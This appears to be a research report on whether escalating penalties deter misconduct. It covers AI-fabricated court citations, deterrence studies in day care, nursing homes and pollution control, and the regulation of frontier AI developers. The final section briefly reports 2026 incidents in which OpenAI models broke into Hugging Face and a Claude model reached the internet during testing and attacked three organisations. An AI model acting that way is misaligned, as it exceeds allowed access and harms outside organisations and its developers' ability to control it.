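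Detectors are not very reliable. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers, and that paraphrasing AI text cut one detector's accuracy from 70 percent to under 5 percent. The Stanford researchers found that a single detector could flag anything from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. These are good reasons to doubt estimates of the exact level of AI use, but not to doubt that it rose sharply. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, so false alarms cannot explain the increase they found. If the detector missed some AI text, the true share would be higher.

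Decisions about fabricated citations increased faster than AI use in federal complaints. Of the decisions known at the end of 2025, only about 70 dated from before that year, or roughly nine a quarter. The first quarter of 2026 had 462, about fifty times as many, whereas the share of complaints with AI text grew eighteenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Growth in AI use therefore may not account for the whole rise. Better detection probably accounts for part of the rest, since Charlotin started looking only in April 2025 and may have missed many older decisions. But it is also possible that AI-assisted filings became no less likely to contain fabricated citations during those years, despite the sanctions. Complaints are an imperfect guide to AI use, because lawyers cite most of their cases in later briefs.

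### Models that improved, then slipped

The models also changed, and they did not always improve. Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models, each once the default for free users. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked these in the legal databases Westlaw and CourtListener, and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference.

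About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A low error rate per citation can still produce many briefs with false citations. If errors occurred independently, an unchecked brief with ten citations would contain at least one false citation 94 percent of the time with GPT-3.5, 12 percent with the best GPT-4o and 49 percent with GPT-5.1. Real errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower these shares. Newer models also put more citations in each document. At GPT-4o's error rate, going from ten citations to twenty raises the chance of a false one from 12 to 22 percent. The newer models also cited more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

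A fine's deterrent effect also depends on how often unchecked briefs contain fakes. In the earlier example, where one in ten did, a $5,000 fine had an expected cost of $250. At GPT-5.1's rate, the expected cost would be about $1,200.

Newer models have since replaced all eight, so Charlotin may well be right that better models explain the decline in 2026. But Liu and colleagues' results show that a newer model is not necessarily safer.

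Demir tested more recent models on a different task. Six inexpensive chatbot models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several holdings the cited case supported. On the 1,670 questions where the right answer was "none of these", the models still picked a holding 38 to 86 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did worst. A multiple-choice test on low reasoning settings differs greatly from drafting a brief with the best available model, but the results suggest that misstated holdings may persist after invented cases become rare. Demir also reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. If errors are shifting towards this kind, which is harder to spot, the count could fall partly because people catch fewer of them.

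### Small firms and the price of checking

The 114 cases that Pfefferkorn examined involved 129 law firms and government offices. Sixty-five were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, together 90 percent of the total. Two of the others had more than a thousand lawyers. Small practices are a large part of the American profession, so the 90 percent would be more informative if compared with their share of all filings. Large firms may also find and withdraw more of their mistakes before a judge writes about them.

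Even so, the pattern is what Becker's condition would predict, because checking takes more time and money for a lawyer with no assistant, no librarian and a limited research subscription. Hicks writes that Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, offers free tools for checking citations against court records. These should make it nearly free to confirm that a case exists, at least for people who know about them.

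Paying for a legal database does not by itself prevent fabricated citations. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the AI tool; ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those and Westlaw's AI tools in six. An evaluation that Demir cites found that commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries. Lawyers who pay for such a tool may reasonably expect it to be safe, and may check its output less carefully than a free chatbot's.

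Pfefferkorn suggests that every court could require lawyers to declare that they understand AI's failings and have trained their staff, and that state bars could make training compulsory. She expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file fakes anyway, and concedes that neither measure would help self-represented litigants.

### People caught more than once

Specific deterrence concerns what people do after their own penalty, so repeat offenders are the most direct evidence on it. In Pfefferkorn's sample of 114 cases, five lawyers appeared more than once, accounting for 12 cases. Four were in two cases each, and William Panichi, a family lawyer, was in four within 30 days.

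This does not show that penalties failed to change them. Panichi may have filed all of his papers before the first decision against him, and judges and opponents probably check a known offender's briefs more closely. A penalty could also halve a careless lawyer's chance of filing another fake and still leave that lawyer far more likely than an average colleague to file one. The small number of repeat offenders does not show that penalties worked either, because most of the cases dated from 2025 and few of the lawyers had had much time to offend again.

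There is clearer evidence that some people keep submitting fabricated material within a single case. The New York State Bar Association describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. After the other side pointed this out, he called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fakes. His reply brief admitted "a serious error" but included still more, and his papers ended up with 23 fake citations. Masnick reports a similar case in June 2026, in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. Kumar, the lawyer whom the English tribunal struck off, had also used AI to write his correction.

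These lawyers had faced a challenge but, as far as the accounts show, not yet a penalty, so their cases are evidence about warnings. They also suggest that a warning can fail because someone who is embarrassed and short of time goes back to the tool that caused the trouble.

Self-represented litigants pose a different problem. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting were substantially more likely than others to come from people appearing in his sample for the first time. These people had no earlier penalty of their own to deter them. Many had more to lose from a bad complaint than from a typical fine. Courts dismissed 61 percent of the complaints with signs of AI drafting, compared with 54 percent of the rest, though the first group may simply have included more weak claims.

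### What software can check

Automated checking could make fakes rarer and easier to catch. To test it, Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 short texts, most of them excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84 percent of the false citations, and it reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names. But its overall score, which also penalised false alarms, was only 55 percent, so more than half of its warnings must have been wrong. It also took about 15 steps per excerpt, which makes checking every brief expensive.

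False alarms would be an even larger share of the warnings in ordinary use, because about a quarter of the citations in the test were false and real briefs presumably contain far fewer. A clerk who received mostly mistaken warnings might soon ignore them. Some of the software's failures came from a lack of public access to court decisions and page numbers, an obstacle that self-represented litigants also face.

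Newer software may do better. Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting a chatbot's choice of holding only when a second model agreed, but a person then had to review the questions on which the two models disagreed.

The software's effect on Charlotin's count depends on who uses it. If lawyers and litigants run it before filing, there will be fewer fabricated citations to find. If courts and opponents adopt it first, the count will jump, and penalties may seem to have stopped working just when the risk of getting caught has gone up.

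### An audit of ordinary filings

Checking filings that nobody has complained about would avoid all of these problems. Auditors could draw briefs at random from before and after a new penalty, as in the Florida comparison, and confirm each suspected fake without knowing which period the brief came from. Checking a few hundred briefs from before 2022 would also show how often lawyers made citation errors without AI. Liu and colleagues' software found several such errors in old briefs to state supreme courts.

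A simple before-and-after check needs about 4,700 briefs from each period to have the same 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the starting rate is 5 percent, about 900 briefs from each period would be enough to detect a halving. It would therefore make sense to begin with self-represented litigants, if their rate proves higher, and to sample lawyers separately. Better AI models could still have caused a fall in one court, so the auditors would also need comparison courts that the penalty did not affect.

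The same audit would also measure how often fabricated citations are caught, which can't be learned from counting decisions. Suppose the auditors find 100 briefs with invented cases, and court records show that an opponent or judge noticed five of them. The chance of getting caught is then 5 percent, a tenth of what the worked example on fines assumed, so the fines needed to deter would be ten times as large. Repeating the audit each year would show whether a rising count of decisions reflected more fabrication or better detection.

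Testing specific deterrence requires a different sample, made up of lawyers already caught with a fake. In courts that assign cases to judges at random, some of these lawyers will draw a judge who usually fines and others a judge who usually warns. Auditors could check everything both groups file over the next two years. If the lawyers who drew the stricter judges file fewer fakes, the penalty is the likely reason, because the judges were assigned by chance. Any one court may have too few such lawyers, so the study would have to combine many courts.

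Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the US federal courts. This would make the count less dependent on one researcher's searches and give judges the shared record of past offenders that Harrington's model requires. The reports would still cover only people who had been caught.

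## What tests of escalation in business, pollution control and care homes found

Researchers in some older fields of regulation have had better data than courts have on fabricated citations. They could count every parent who arrived late at a day-care centre, or send inspectors to the same nursing home twice.

### When a small fine made things worse

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Each late parent kept a teacher at work after closing time. For the first four weeks they only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then fined parents about $3 for arriving more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. At the six centres, lateness rose and settled at almost twice its earlier level. It did not fall back when the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

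"A Fine Is a Price" sums up Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation. Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher, and most parents felt they shouldn't. Afterwards, the same parent was buying extra childcare at a low price. Gneezy and Rustichini add that a penalty can also give people information. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they came late, and they learned from the fine that it would cost them $3.

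The $100 costs order against the Canadian immigration lawyer carries a similar risk, because lawyers who read the decision learn how little a first offence may cost. But he also had to explain himself to a judge, who criticised him in a published decision. The parents in Haifa did not have to explain themselves to a judge, so a small court fine is less likely than theirs to feel like a fee.

Later work casts doubt on how often fines backfire. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues asked online participants to read descriptions of the day-care situation and say how late they expected to be. Fines reduced the lateness participants expected, and the researchers found no sign of the moral shift that Gneezy and Rustichini described. This is weaker evidence than the original experiment because people may not act as they say they would.

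A French town's move from warnings to penalties is closer to what courts have done than the Haifa experiment is. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the 32 children's centres run by Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. The town already sent a letter of reproach to parents who collected their children late, and in January 2013 it added a fine. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 percent.

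The two fines differed in several ways. The French one rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Parents helped design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the money lateness cost. Deschamps and Pénin think these features kept parents from seeing the fine as a price. They could be right, but the town introduced all the features at once, so the figures can't show which ones mattered. There was also no comparison town without a fine. Lateness was rare to begin with, at about 0.6 percent of pickups, which suggests that most parents were already trying to be on time.

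For courts, the size of a fine may therefore matter less than whether the judge explains the harm. A $500 fine with an explanation of how the fabricated material harmed the other side is roughly what the French town did, while a standard charge with no explanation is closer to the one in Haifa.

### Certainty against severity

Under Becker's condition, the chance of a penalty and its size are interchangeable. John Braithwaite, who co-wrote *Responsive Regulation*, and Toni Makkai tested this in Australian nursing homes. Scandals in the 1980s, including residents left for hours in wet sheets, had led the federal government to introduce 31 standards of care in 1987. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the heads of 410 homes between May 1988 and March 1990, soon after inspectors had rated each home on all 31 standards.

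Nursing homes were a favourable place to look for deterrence. They had about 40 employees on average and usually no middle managers, so a director who feared a penalty could simply tell the staff to comply. The interviewers asked each director how likely the authorities were to find out if the home kept breaching six standards, how likely each of five sanctions was to follow, and how bad each would be. The sanctions ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. From the answers the researchers calculated

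expected penalty = the sum, over all five sanctions, of (chance of detection × chance of the sanction × its severity).

Homes whose directors expected a larger penalty did not comply better, contrary to Becker's account. The correlation between the expected penalty and the inspectors' ratings was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. How severe directors thought any one sanction was made no clear difference either. The typical director thought losing the licence was 16 times as bad as the $2,000 fine, but homes were no better run when their directors dreaded losing it more than other directors did.

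Braithwaite and Makkai looked for cases where deterrence theory might still hold. They separately examined profit-making homes, the 64 directors who owned all or part of their homes, and directors who said they had thought about sanctions, and found no stronger effect in any of these groups. They also sorted the standards by how much it would cost to meet them. Apart from one measure of detection, only five of 174 tests for a deterrent effect were statistically significant, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance.

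The exception was the perceived chance that the state government would detect breaches. Compliance was slightly better where directors thought this more likely, with a correlation of 0.10, but the effect disappeared when the researchers put all the sanctions into one model. The perceived chance of federal detection had no effect, even though the federal government had written the standards and did most of the inspecting. The study is often cited as evidence that certainty matters more than severity, and its results do lean that way, but an effect this small is a weak basis for a general rule.

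Another reason for caution in applying the result to courts is that the directors, on average, put the chance of federal detection at 76 percent, which the researchers thought unrealistically high. We can't learn much about lawyers who expect to get away with it from a study of people who nearly all expect to be caught. Inspectors had also visited each home before the interview, which may have shaped the director's answers.

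Evidence on individuals is more consistent. Braithwaite and Makkai report that earlier surveys, mostly about juvenile crime and tax, gave reasonable support for a deterrent effect from the perceived certainty of punishment, but very little for one from its perceived severity. Disapproval from family and others had a much stronger effect than official penalties. The finding on certainty and severity agrees with a view that Becker attributed to people with judicial experience, and his model can explain it if offenders prefer risk.

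A simpler reason may be that people have some idea whether they will be caught but rarely find out what the penalty is. Another is that getting caught is unpleasant even if no penalty follows. A lawyer whose opponent points out a fake case has to tell the client, whatever the judge does later.

Deterrence also depends on whether people correctly judge their risk of being caught. According to NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation*, research on ordinary crime shows that would-be offenders largely underestimate the risk of getting caught and punished. If lawyers do the same, publishing how fakes were discovered might deter more than publishing the fines. Catching twice as many fakes should also deter more than doubling the fine.

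### How the inspectors behaved

Makkai and Braithwaite's second nursing home study, *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), again found partial support for the idea that certainty of detection deters breaches. It also found that threats of sanctions improved compliance among unemotional managers and worsened it among emotional ones. If both reactions are common, they can cancel out in an average, which may partly explain why the first study found so little. Homes whose managers felt guilty about breaches complied better later. However, the researchers warn that it would be "folly" to conclude that regulation can work without sanctions.

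*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) compares care home inspection teams by their attitudes. Some believed in reintegrative shaming, which means making clear that a breach is wrong while treating the person responsible as someone who can regain good standing. Others were tolerant and understanding, and the rest tended to stigmatise offenders. Compliance improved after visits from the reintegrative teams and fell by about the same amount after visits from the stigmatising teams. The results for the tolerant teams were in between.

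This finding is awkward for those who want courts to be gentle and for those who want them to be harsh. Teams that were only understanding did worse than teams that disapproved and then let the matter rest. Among the American judges, Wilner came closest to the reintegrative approach in *Lacey*, where he condemned the conduct but spared the lawyers who had apologised. The order in *Johnson* that the lawyers send the decision to all their clients is closer to stigmatising them.

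But the teams already held these attitudes, so something else about the teams might explain the difference. Reintegrative shaming also had no effect where the home and the team had no continuing link. Lawyers who appear before the same few judges every month have such a link, but most self-represented litigants and lawyers who file a single case in a distant court do not.

Fair treatment might also make people more willing to comply. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) tested this in 341 of the homes. Inspectors revisited them, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first visit, and the researchers sent a questionnaire to the directors still in post. Of several aspects of fairness, only the director's sense of having had some control over the process was associated with improved compliance. A director might feel this because inspectors took notice of what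 they said, for example. Treating homes consistently did not have a clear effect of its own. The directors answered after the second inspection, so some may have felt listened to because that inspection had gone well.

If the finding is right, orders to explain a filing not only gather evidence but also help by letting the filer speak before the judge decides. Resentment can also cause harm. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing home association as saying that administrators who think a fine is unfair take the money out of food and medical supplies. A law firm could likewise pass a fine on to its clients in their bills.

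In an experiment in Canberra, some drink-drivers went to court and others went to a restorative justice conference, a meeting meant to make offenders face the harm and put it right. *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism* reports that the choice between them had no direct effect on reoffending, but that both procedures reduced it when they led drivers to see the law as more legitimate. The result suggests that courts may not change behaviour just by replacing fines with training courses, or the reverse.

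### Do firms notice a responsive regulator?

The nursing home studies test parts of responsive regulation. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, observe that researchers had rarely tested the whole theory and show that it can mean two things. One version is tit-for-tat, as in Scholz's game. In the restorative justice version, enforcement should repair the harm and win the firm's commitment to the rules. The tit-for-tat version succeeds if firms comply, whatever they think of the regulator, but the restorative version must also change their attitudes, so a study of it should measure attitudes as well as compliance.

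In related work, Parker and Nielsen also studied how businesses saw the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They found that businesses that saw it as a threat did somewhat more to manage their own compliance. Where businesses saw it as both strong and fair, their attitudes to compliance also improved. This supports the theory, but only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC this way.

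These results concern how firms organised compliance, not how often they broke the law. People in a firm can ignore an excellent policy, as the partner in *Johnson* did. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because businesses that already took the rules seriously may have had friendlier dealings with the regulator.

Still, the small minority is a warning for courts, because even careful escalation gives people no reason to respond if they don't notice it. The ACCC is a single agency, whereas lawyers would have to work out a pattern from the decisions of hundreds of judges who don't coordinate.

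### Penalties that rise with a plant's record

The best evidence for escalation itself comes from American air pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts classify industrial plants as in compliance, regular violators or high-priority violators. High-priority violators face more inspections and higher fines until they fix their problems.

Blundell and colleagues (2019), in a draft of their study, describe a Texas oil refinery. In 2011, after a period of minor violations, a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high-priority violator. It had another minor release in 2012, similar to the earlier ones, but its new status doubled the fine. After two investments in pollution control, it returned to normal scrutiny in 2013. This sequence closely follows Harrington's model, including the return to normal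 scrutiny.

To find out what escalation achieves, the economists used records from 2007 to 2013 with more than 2.5 million observations, each covering one plant for three months. How much a plant gains from investing in cleaner equipment depends on how the regulator in its region and industry treats violators. The economists therefore estimated what inspections, fines and high-priority status cost plants from when they chose to invest. In the draft, high-priority status alone was as costly as a fine of $10,900 every three months, perhaps because it hurt a plant's reputation with its neighbours.

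Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) then simulated a system without escalation. In the published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, they estimate that pollution damage would be 164 percent higher if plants paid the same total in fines. Fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep damage at its actual level. Each dollar of fines prevents far more damage under escalation because plants spend money to escape the high rate, not just to avoid the next fine.

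Nobody actually ended escalation, so these figures depend on the model and its assumption that plants weigh future costs sensibly. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2019 draft, the same two estimates were 267 percent and over 600 percent.

The draft's results also suggest that making fines rise more steeply for high-priority violators would have had only a small long-run effect. Most of the benefit came from simply treating repeat offenders differently. If lawyers respond as industrial plants do, courts would gain more by keeping a shared record of past sanctions, which they mostly lack, than by raising the top penalty from $15,000 to $30,000.

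### Twice as many inspections in India

Despite the apparent importance of certainty, more frequent inspections raised compliance only slightly in one experiment. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to randomly assign extra visits that doubled the inspection rate at one group of factories.

The researchers attribute this result to how well the regulator had been choosing its targets. When it chose freely, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the costs of regulation fell mainly on those polluters, so the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a factory about half as much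 as one in the other group. In Becker's terms, doubling the chance of detection achieves little if the penalty is close to zero.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. This figure comes from a simulation based on their experiment, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct finding that extra random inspections did little. The regulator also had poor information about how much each factory polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

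A court could make the same mistake by checking citations at random but only warning the lawyers it catches. Random checks remain the right way to measure how common fakes are. To deter them, courts would do better to check filings from lawyers who have been sanctioned before, as long as a real penalty follows when they find a fake. For all other lawyers, judges know even less about whom to check than the Indian inspectors, who had some idea which factories were dirty.

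### What the reviews of corporate deterrence add

Two overlapping groups of researchers have reviewed the evidence on deterring corporate crime. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, summarised 106 studies. New laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policies such as inspections had a modest but consistent effect on individuals and mixed effects on companies. The evidence on punitive sanctions was too mixed to support a conclusion.

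In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Using several measures together had a consistent effect on both individuals and companies. The researchers recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education, a mix they compare to responsive regulation.

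Neither review shows that punishment fails. Agencies tend to punish the worst firms, which are also the most likely to reoffend, so a study that simply follows punished firms can make an effective penalty look useless. Any comparison of lawyers whom judges fined with lawyers they only warned has the same problem.

Simpson and colleagues rated the evidence they reviewed as low in quality overall and noted that older studies were more likely to find effects, possibly because they were more poorly designed. 3ie, a research organisation that grades reviews, has high confidence in the Simpson review but low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues, whose finding about combined measures is more favourable to responsive regulation.

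Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, finds the later review's conclusions credible but says the review leaves open what kind of mixture works and how to combine punishment with persuasion. Courts face the same question, because a judge who orders a fine, a training course and a disciplinary referral may well change a lawyer's habits without anyone knowing which of the three was responsible.

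### Where the studies agree and clash

Most of this research gives little support to raising penalties while changing nothing else. In the nursing homes, more severe sanctions were not associated with better care, and steeper fines added little to the American system that already escalated penalties. The French fine came with consultation and a reason, so it is not really an exception.

Detection may deter only when it leads to something people want to avoid. That would explain why surveys of individuals and the corporate reviews suggest that checking deters, while doubling inspections in India hardly did. Nursing home staff might want to avoid the embarrassment of a bad report, but factory managers who are used to inspectors overlooking moderate pollution have no similar reason to worry about an inspection.

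The studies are harder to reconcile on whether people weigh the consequences of breaking rules. Blundell and colleagues assume that plants do, and find large effects from escalation. Braithwaite and Makkai tested the same assumption on nursing home directors and found almost no evidence for it. The difference may lie in how large and clear the stakes are. Most plants in the American study faced investments worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and knew their standing with the regulator from an official status. A nursing director deciding how much privacy to give residents has nothing so definite to weigh. One check takes a lawyer little effort, and lawyers have no such official status, so habit probably matters more for them than calculation.

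### Which of these settings is most like a court

Courts deal with many small actors, cheap checks, and detection that is low and uneven. No study has all of these features.

| Setting | Who has to comply | Cost of complying | How breaches come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-care centres | Individual parents | Usually low | Staff see every late pickup |
| Australian nursing homes | Small organisations | Varies by standard | Teams rate every home on all 31 standards |
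| American industrial plants | Industrial companies | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | Regular inspections, with a record of past violations |
| Indian factories | Industrial companies | Varies by factory | Frequent visits to some, few to most |
| Court filings | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | As little as $50 to confirm that cases exist | Whether an opponent or judge happens to look |

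The day-care centres are the closest match for cost and scale. Arriving on time, like looking up a case, usually takes little effort, and people do it as much out of consideration for others as out of fear. A trivial fine is most likely to do harm in that situation. But a lawyer, unlike a late parent, can hope to go unnoticed, so a lawyer who thinks of a $500 fine as a price will also think he probably won't have to pay it.

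The Indian factories are the closer comparison on detection, because most rule-breakers there, as in court, are rarely checked. The experiment suggests that a modest increase in checking will achieve less than hoped unless ordinary offenders also face consequences. The same increase could achieve more in court, though, because a lawyer needs only a few minutes and a free database to comply, while a factory may need new equipment.

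A small law practice, like a nursing home, has one person in charge who can change how everyone works. The weak results on severity are therefore more relevant to sole practitioners than the refinery results are. Sole practitioners made up half of the firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's sample. The American plants are the least similar overall, and the findings there about records would apply mainly to lawyers and firms that file often.

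The parents, nursing homes and factories in these studies all expected to deal with the same authority again, but a self-represented litigant with one case usually does not. Courts can therefore learn very little from these studies about how to respond to the people who file most of the known fakes.

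## Applying the evidence to companies that release frontier models

Only a few companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies expect to deal with the same regulators for years, so studies of refineries and nursing homes may apply better to them than to people who go to court once. Regulators began using their powers over these companies in earnest after two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both incidents.

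### From a voluntary code to a recall

European and American authorities can take the following measures against a developer, listed roughly from softest to hardest.

| Measure | Who can use it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code of practice | European Commission | None for declining to sign |
| Demand for documents or answers | European Commission, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | In the EU, the full EU fine for misleading answers |
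| Penalty under a state transparency law | California; New York from 2027 | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York |
| Order to comply or reduce a risk | European Commission | The full EU fine for ignoring it |
| EU fine | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | European Commission | The full EU fine for ignoring it, on top of lost sales |

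The Commission published the code in July 2025. Twenty-one companies have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and mainly checks whether signatories follow the code. Other developers must show that they comply another way, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says they may get more requests for information and access to their models. This resembles the two groups in Harrington's model, except that a company enters the stricter group by declining to sign, not by getting caught.

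The code is backed by binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, allows fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so a careless developer has less protection than a careless lawyer in New York. The same maximum fine applies if a company gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. The July 27, 2026 version marks no changes to this article from the EU's recent amendments to the Act.

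Before ordering anything, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can then make the company's promises binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies offer to change their behaviour and avoid a finding that they broke the law. This gives developers a reason to cooperate and a way back to good standing. If they break their promises, the Commission can reopen the case.

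The European Commission can also start with a severe measure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to a breach. On paper, this answers Baldwin and Black's objection that a regulator facing a possible catastrophe cannot begin with mild measures.

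### Questions in Brussels

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, calls the AI Office's approach before August 2026 very cooperative. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model.

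OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's breaches. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

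These steps follow the enforcement pyramid closely, but they are slow. Five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal case. It has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company could replace the model several times before being fined.

The case may also fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. American judges faced a similar gap because Rule 11 excludes the exchange of evidence before trial. In *Johnson*, they used an older power to fill that gap, but the Commission has no obvious equivalent.

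### Small penalties and a lawsuit in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. Enforcing a company's own promises lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

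The bill became milder as it passed through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of $1 billion in damage, which is 1,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

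New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with one in Illinois and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under the terms agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's, its maximum penalty rises for repeat violations, but $3 million is still very little for these companies.

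California's attorney general has moved faster than the Commission. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. His *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The title of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) indicates that part of the case rests on public nuisance, a legal claim much older than AI.

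The FTC is also relying on an old power, its authority over unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Under this authority, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

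### Eleven days of revenue

A fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover equals about 11 days of sales. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so the Commission could fine it up to about $12.1 billion in 2026. California can charge $1 million for a violation, which is less than 80 seconds of Alphabet's revenue.

Suppose that skipping a safety test would let Google release a model a month early and earn an extra $2 billion, a figure invented for illustration. By Becker's condition, the maximum EU fine would deter Google if the chance of paying it were above about one in six. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, even a certain fine would be smaller than the gain. In California, Google would have to expect 2,000 separate penalties to match the gain.

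Fast growth weakens the EU fine further, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1 percent of its current revenue. Keeping a model off the European market could cost such a company far more, and that loss, unlike a fine, would grow with its sales.

### Developers and lawyers compared

The conditions under which theory expects escalation to deter look quite different for developers.

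| Condition | Lawyers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Some still trust chatbots too much | They know the rules, but nobody is sure how much testing is enough |
| Affordable checking | As little as $50 to confirm that cases exist | Possibly weeks of delay while rivals release models |
| Detection | Anyone with a database can look up a case | Outsiders depend heavily on what companies disclose |
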